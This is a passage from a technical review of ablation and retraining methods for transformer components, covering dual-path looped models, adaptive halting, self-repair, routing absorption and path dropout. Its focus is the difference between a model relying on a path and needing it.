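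The dual-path model's step router also has two roles, although it never stops the loop. Its weights determine how much each state contributes to the output, and therefore how much direct error signal that state receives in training. If the router gave the fourth state little weight early on, training would do little to make the fourth pass useful, and nothing would push the router to increase the weight. The 0.07 nats lost by dropping that pass on GSM8K may therefore reflect how the fourth pass was trained more than how useful a fourth pass could be. Popescu and colleagues trained a prediction at every pass, so their forced counts are easier to interpret than the dual-path model's.

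### One count for every token

A forced count gives every token the same number of passes, whether or not the token benefits from them. In *AdaPonderLM*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to set the number of passes separately for each token. After each pass, their model averages the embeddings of a token's predicted next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and adds the result to that token's embedding. A gate scales this addition. Once the gate falls below 0.0001, the token stops iterating permanently, and later passes reuse its stored attention keys and values.

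A training penalty pushes the lowest tenth of the gate values down further. When Song and colleagues applied it to a 2.8-billion-parameter model, compute fell from 4 to 3.8 times that of a single pass, and the validation loss stayed at 1.83. They describe the saving as about 10%, but these figures give 5%. In the smaller models they trained from scratch, the loss was 2.66 with halting and 2.67 without it at 70 million parameters, and 2.29 with halting and 2.27 without it at 410 million.

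Song and colleagues also report that learned halting consistently beat fixed pruning at the same compute. They conclude that the gates lower the average number of passes and also direct passes to the right tokens. If so, the loss from a forced count comes partly from cutting passes equally for tokens that require different numbers of them, and letting the model select which tokens get fewer passes could reduce the loss.

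The dual-path averages may hide the same kind of variation. An average increase of 0.07 nats at three passes could mean that loss rises slightly on every token, or that it rises by 0.7 nats on a tenth of them and stays the same on the rest. Forcing three passes on arithmetic tokens alone, with an equal number of random tokens as a control, would test more directly whether arithmetic tokens rely on the loop. It would also leave their learned gates unchanged, so the wide path wouldn't have to take over as it does when the experimenter closes the deep gate.

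## Relying on a path and needing it

Gate overrides and forced iteration counts measure how much a trained model relies on a path. They don't measure how much the model needs the path, meaning how much worse it would predict if trained without it from the start. A model can rely heavily on a path even if training without that path would have produced equally good predictions.

A toy model with two adjustable numbers, a and b, shows how a model can rely on a part it doesn't need. Its prediction is a + b, the target is 10, and training reduces the squared error. If both numbers start at 0, every training step changes them by the same amount, so both end at 5. Setting b to 0 then gives a prediction of 5 and a squared error of 25. But a model trained with a alone would reach 10 and have no error, so b wasn't needed.

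Something similar probably happens in a dual-path layer. Both paths start with updates close to zero and equal gates, and each learns to correct the error the other leaves. Later layers learn to use the sum of the two. Training doesn't require either path to produce the full update by itself.

### Models trained with one path

Frey and colleagues trained single-path models with the same compute per layer as their 483-million-parameter dual-path model. They report the results in bits per byte, which is the loss in bits divided by the length of the text in bytes. The conversion to the unit of the override losses is

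nats per token = bits per byte × ln 2 × bytes per token

On WikiText-103, the dual-path model scores 0.939 bits per byte and has a loss of 3.026 nats per token. This implies 3.026 / (0.939 × 0.693) ≈ 4.65 bytes per token, provided both figures come from the same text. The gaps in nats are therefore estimates, and would be 10% smaller if the tokens averaged 4.2 bytes.

| Model | Parameters | Bits per byte | Gap to the dual-path model, in nats per token | Loss increase from closing the other path after training |
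|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-path | 483 million | 0.939 | – | – |
| Wide path only | 719 million | 0.946 | 0.02 | 5.63 |
| Deep path only, four passes | 238 million | 0.992 | 0.17 | 5.06 |

Closing the deep path after training does about 250 times as much damage as training without it, and for the wide path the factor is about 30. The overrides make the deep path look slightly more important on WikiText-103, but training without the wide path does clearly more damage than training without the deep path. The wide-only model's gap of 0.007 bits per byte is small but probably real, since scores varied by only 0.002 to 0.003 between training runs.

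These controls are not exact, because each one uses the freed compute to enlarge the path it keeps. The wide-only model's feed-forward network has an effective width of 16,384, compared with 7,616 for the wide path in the dual-path model. The deep-only model's feed-forward network has a width of 3,264, three times the original deep path's 1,088. The wide-only model also has 49% more parameters than the dual-path model, and the deep-only model has about half as many as the dual-path model. An exact control would train each path alone at its original width, but Frey and colleagues report no such models at this size.

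The paper does include nearly exact controls for a larger model, although it doesn't present them as controls. This 880-million-parameter dual-path model has twice the compute per layer. Its deep path has an effective width of 3,264 and runs four times, the same as the deep-only model in the table. Its wide path has a width of 16,320, almost the same as the wide-only model's 16,384. Comparing the three models shows what happens when one path trains alone and nothing replaces the other. The figures are increases in bits per byte over the larger dual-path model.

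| Test | Deep path left out | Wide path left out |
|---|---|---|
| C4 (web text) | 0.020 | 0.061 |
| WikiText-103 | 0.029 | 0.075 |
| Commonsense questions | 0.026 | 0.063 |
| Mathematics | 0.029 | 0.061 |

On WikiText-103, leaving out the deep path raises the loss by about 0.09 nats per token, and leaving out the wide path raises it by about 0.24. Leaving out the wide path does more harm on every test, but the gap varies. Leaving out the deep path does a third as much harm on web text and nearly half as much on mathematics. This fits the idea that iteration helps more with mathematics, but the larger model's mathematics score varied by 0.008 between training runs, enough to produce much of the difference.

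Frey and colleagues give whole-model override losses only for the smaller model, which has no single-path controls. They did train both single-path controls at two other compute levels, one twice the other, which allows a rough estimate. Halving the compute raised the wide-only score from 0.921 to 0.946 and the deep-only score from 0.946 to 0.992. Even if halving it again raised the scores by twice as much, the wide-only and deep-only models would be only about 0.18 and 0.47 nats worse than the smaller dual-path model. Most of the 5 to 6 nats lost under an override must therefore come from the way this model's parts learned to work together and from the override's side effects on the input scale and the hidden states.

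### A dispensable carry in a looped transformer

Buehlmaier (2026), in *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers*, measured reliance and need on the same small task. The model computes

h_(t+1) = A ⊙ h_t + f(h_t, e)

Here h_t is the state after pass t, e is the encoded input, and f is the correction computed by a transformer block. The carry, A, is the fraction of each entry of the old state that the model keeps (⊙ multiplies entry by entry). Information can move from one pass to the next through the carry or through the block.

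The task was to copy a symbol across a gap of up to six filler tokens. Each position could attend only to itself and the position before it, so the symbol could move only one position per pass. With 14 possible symbols, guessing would be right 7% of the time.

| Model | Accuracy at a gap of six |
|---|---|
| Trained with a learned carry | 100% |
| Trained with the carry fixed at 0.5, 0.02 or 0 | 100% in all three cases |
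| Trained with a learned carry, then carry set to 0 | 14% |
| The same model, carry set to 0.5 | 100% |

Models trained with no carry learned the task just as well, although the override alone would suggest that the carry holds the model's memory. The model trained with a carry relied on it even though training had hardly changed its value. Its largest carry started at 0.5 and ended at 0.487. Zeroing the carry removes any information it holds and also changes the scale of the state, and Buehlmaier doesn't determine which caused the failure.

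The block gave the opposite result. Buehlmaier cut the block's access to the old state and trained a new model, which got 9% right at a gap of four. The same altered model got 100% with unrestricted attention, so the cut had removed its ability to relay the symbol but not its ability to copy. With restricted attention, the model also provably needs that access, because the carry can't move information between positions and a block that receives only the input can't get information from beyond the neighbouring position, however long the model trains.

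A failed training run without a path is weaker evidence that a model needs the path than such a proof. With no carry, one of ten runs never learned the task, but changing the order of the data, the starting weights or the learning rate fixed it. When Buehlmaier trained with a varying number of passes, a carry of 0.5 still worked, though unevenly, while models with carries of 0.02 and 0 stayed near chance. Buehlmaier suspects that the carry makes training easier, much as a residual connection does. If so, the model needs the carry to learn under that procedure, though weights that solve the task without it may exist. All the trained models were tiny, with states of 32 numbers or fewer.

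### Learned gates against random gates

A model may also rely on its learned gates without needing them. Shuffling the gates between tokens made the dual-path model predict worse, but it didn't show how well a model would do if its gates had never been trained.

In *Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention*, Aquino-Michaels (2026) trained a 31-million-parameter transformer with gates on attention, where each gate scales how strongly one token attends to another. After 50,000 training steps, the model with learned gates had a perplexity of 48.73, and a model whose gates stayed at random values had 49.83, a difference of only 0.02 nats per token. An ordinary model without gates reached 37.32, so both kinds of gate made the model worse.

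The same gates were much more useful on a model that couldn't adapt. When Aquino-Michaels froze the ordinary model and trained only the gates, perplexity was 37.29 with learned gates and 46.86 with random ones, a difference of 0.23 nats. Aquino-Michaels calls the contrast "routing absorption": when the model and gates train together, the model adapts to whatever the gates do, so learned gates improve little on random ones.

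One comparison does not fit this explanation well. A model trained with random gates should handle them better than one given them only after training, but its perplexity was higher (49.83 versus 46.86). Joint training may have been harder or too short, which could also have limited the learned gates' performance.

An experiment on Qwen3-1.7B, a larger pretrained model, gives clearer evidence of adaptation. Aquino-Michaels put gates on all 28 layers and varied how many layers' attention weights could change during fine-tuning:

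| Layers free to adapt | Perplexity, learned gates | Perplexity, random gates | Difference in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.71 | 42.26 | 1.37 |
| 2 | 10.13 | 23.07 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 10.03 | 21.04 | 0.74 |
| 8 | 10.48 | 17.40 | 0.51 |

The gap narrows almost entirely because the random gates do better. It is still large with eight layers free, so the near-tie in the small model may not hold in a large one.

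Aquino-Michaels reports that removing the gates from the jointly trained small model after training had little effect. Its dependence on gating appeared only in a harsher test, in which each token could attend only to the 64 positions picked by a newly trained gate. Perplexity was then 601.6 for the jointly trained model and 48.6 for the ordinary one, although the new gates picked the right positions about equally well in both. The jointly trained model had adapted to soft gates and failed when all-or-nothing choices replaced them.

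Gates on whole paths are more like the routing in mixture-of-experts models than like gates on attention entries. Aquino-Michaels cites a 2021 finding by Roller and colleagues that assigning tokens to experts with a fixed hash function can match learned routing. Aquino-Michaels suspects that absorption occurs because the model has so many more parameters than the gates, about 80 times as many in the small transformer. The dual-path model has about 20,000 times as many, since its gates have only 1,538 parameters per layer.

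Training a dual-path model with both gates fixed at 0.5, or with a frozen random gate projection, would show how much learned gating adds. Frey and colleagues report no such model. If it scored close to 0.939 bits per byte on WikiText-103, learned gates would add little to performance, even though shuffling them harms a model trained with them.

### Compensation by other components

A loss increase can also be misleadingly small. When a researcher removes one component of a language model, later components often change their output to partly compensate, which is called self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that ablating one attention layer could cause another to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly silences parts of a network during training, so a model doesn't need to be trained with missing parts to compensate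 for them.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) examines the effect in individual attention heads of GPT-2 small. On sentences that the model should complete with one of two names, three heads copy the right name to the output. Ablating them changed the contributions of all the later heads. Some of these later heads had been lowering the right name's score, while others had not lowered it much and began to raise it only after the ablation. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that self-repair occurs across ordinary pretraining text but is imperfect and noisy.

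Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensating components don't react to damage at all. On their true-or-false task, one or two neurons in each model carried just over half of the preference for the right answer. Many later components opposed this signal in proportion to its strength, even in the intact model, so weakening the signal weakened the opposition too. A component's contribution followed

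E(λ) = own + γλ

where λ is 1 at the signal's normal strength and 0 when it is gone. With own = 1 and γ = −3, a component contributes −2 normally and +1 without the signal. With own = 3 and γ = −3, it contributes 0 normally and +3 without the signal. It would look like a backup that switches on in an emergency, although its response to the signal never changed.

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later components, of which 52 opposed the signal and 16 reinforced it. They chose components linked to words for truth and falsehood, so these proportions may not be typical. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the formula, and all seven opposed the signal. The formula therefore explains much of self-repair on these tasks, but perhaps not all.

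Suppose component A adds 6 to the correct answer's lead, component B subtracts a third of whatever A adds, and the rest of the model adds 3. The lead is 3 + 6 − 2 = 7. Without A, B subtracts nothing and the lead is 3, so removing A lowers the lead by 4, although A added 6. This drop correctly measures how much the model relies on A, but it understates how much A adds in normal operation.

Redundancy can hide a component's role even more completely. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) tested models that process images and text on cases where the image conflicts with what the model has learned. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating a group of 21 heads changed some answers, and in 85.5% of those cases, removing any single head would not have changed the answer. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was 35.3%. Removing single heads still reduced the answer's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 points, so a continuous score such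 as cross-entropy can detect contributions that accuracy misses. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) finds backups by removing the main components first, then testing which of the remaining ones have become important.

The whole-model overrides are less prone to this kind of error, since closing the deep path in all 16 layers leaves no other deep path to compensate. Removing it from a single layer would leave 15 others, and the gates in later layers could also change in response. An experimenter could test for this by recording the gates in a normal run and reusing them after the removal. If the loss rose more with the recorded gates than with newly computed ones, the gates had been compensating.

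*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* reports that compensation in a vision model depended on what the removed block computed, not just on the size of the disturbance. Adding random noise to a dual-path layer might therefore not trigger the compensation that removing a path would.

### Retraining after a removal

Retraining is an established way to separate the effect of missing information from that of unfamiliar inputs. In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues introduced ROAR ("remove and retrain"), a test of methods that rank an image's pixels by importance. (This is a different Hooker from the critic of permutation importance.) The researcher blanks out the highest-ranked pixels in both the training and test images, trains a new network on the altered training images, and measures how far accuracy falls. Without retraining, accuracy might fall because the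 network had never seen images with blanked-out pixels. The new network has trained on such images, so its drop in accuracy measures how much useful information the remaining pixels lack. Tian (2026) notes in *Beyond receptive fields* that retraining overturned the earlier ranking of the methods.

Tian made a similar comparison for parts of networks that labelled positions along simulated genomes. Some blocks in these networks brought in information from distant positions. Tian removed those blocks from trained networks and also trained new networks without them. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, with four kinds of normalisation.

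| Normalisation averages over | Lost when blocks are removed after training | Lost when training without them |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no normalisation) | 42.5 | 37.4 |
| Each position separately | 43.7 | 37.4 |
| The whole sequence | 41.7 | 4.2 |
| The whole sequence and groups of channels | 41.0 | 4.5 |

Removing the blocks after training reduced performance by about the same amount in every row, so that test couldn't distinguish networks that needed the blocks from networks that hardly did. Normalising over the whole sequence gives every position a summary of the entire input. Each removed block contained some of these normalisation layers, so removing it also removed part of the summary. A network trained without the blocks got the summary through its remaining normalisation layers.

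The dual-path model normalises each token separately, so it doesn't have this problem. But an override can change the input scale as well as remove a path, and the rest of the network can't adapt to the new scale as it could in a single-path model trained from scratch.

The usual objection to retraining is that it studies a different model. Buehlmaier's results show that models with the same score can differ widely. The models trained on gaps of two to six in turn, and those with and without a carry ended up solving the gap of six equally well. When tested again on the gap of two, successful models without a carry got 39 to 100% right, compared with 0 to 23% for those with a learned carry. Buehlmaier has no explanation for the difference. Training a model without a carry can show that the task doesn't require one, but not how the original model used its carry.

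Retraining can also miss a path that the original model uses. If two paths could each learn the same facts, a model trained with only one of them might do as well as the original, even if the original stored all the facts in the other. Tian accepts that removal and retraining test different things, and considers removal the right test if it takes out only the component. A designer deciding whether to build a deep path into the next model would want the retrained result. To explain or edit an existing model, someone would need to intervene on that model.

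### Training with paths dropped at random

Some training methods prepare a network to run with parts missing. FractalNet, an image network that Larsson, Maire and Shakhnarovich introduced in 2016, has parallel paths of different lengths. Randomly dropping paths during training discourages them from depending on each other. LayerDrop, which Fan, Grave and Joulin introduced in 2019, randomly skips whole transformer layers during training so that the finished model can run with fewer layers.

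After this kind of training, removing a path no longer puts the network in an unfamiliar state, so the loss increase should mostly reflect the missing computation. The increase still measures reliance, but in a model whose training was designed to reduce that reliance. A small increase therefore wouldn't show that a model trained without dropping paths also relies little on the path. The full network may also perform worse after this training, because the same weights have to work in several configurations.

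Aquino-Michaels found a large performance drop of this kind after training the small transformer with a new random attention mask at every step. With full attention restored, the model had a perplexity of 78.2, compared with 37.3 for the ordinary model, a difference of 0.74 nats in loss. But that training was extreme, since each mask kept only 64 of 512 positions. Dropping one path of a dual-path layer in, say, a tenth of the training sequences would be much gentler.

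To apply this to the dual-path model, an experimenter could sometimes replace a path's output with its input during training, which leaves the input scale unchanged. The experimenter should also report the full model's loss, to show whether making the model less dependent on each path worsened its overall performance.

An option that takes less compute would be to remove a path from the existing model, continue training, and plot the loss as the rest of the model adapts. The loss increase at the first step measures reliance. If most of it disappeared within a few hundred steps, the remaining path probably only needed to adjust to working alone. If the loss levelled off well above that of the same path trained from scratch, the old weights would be limiting the model, and the result would overstate the need for the missing path even after long further training.
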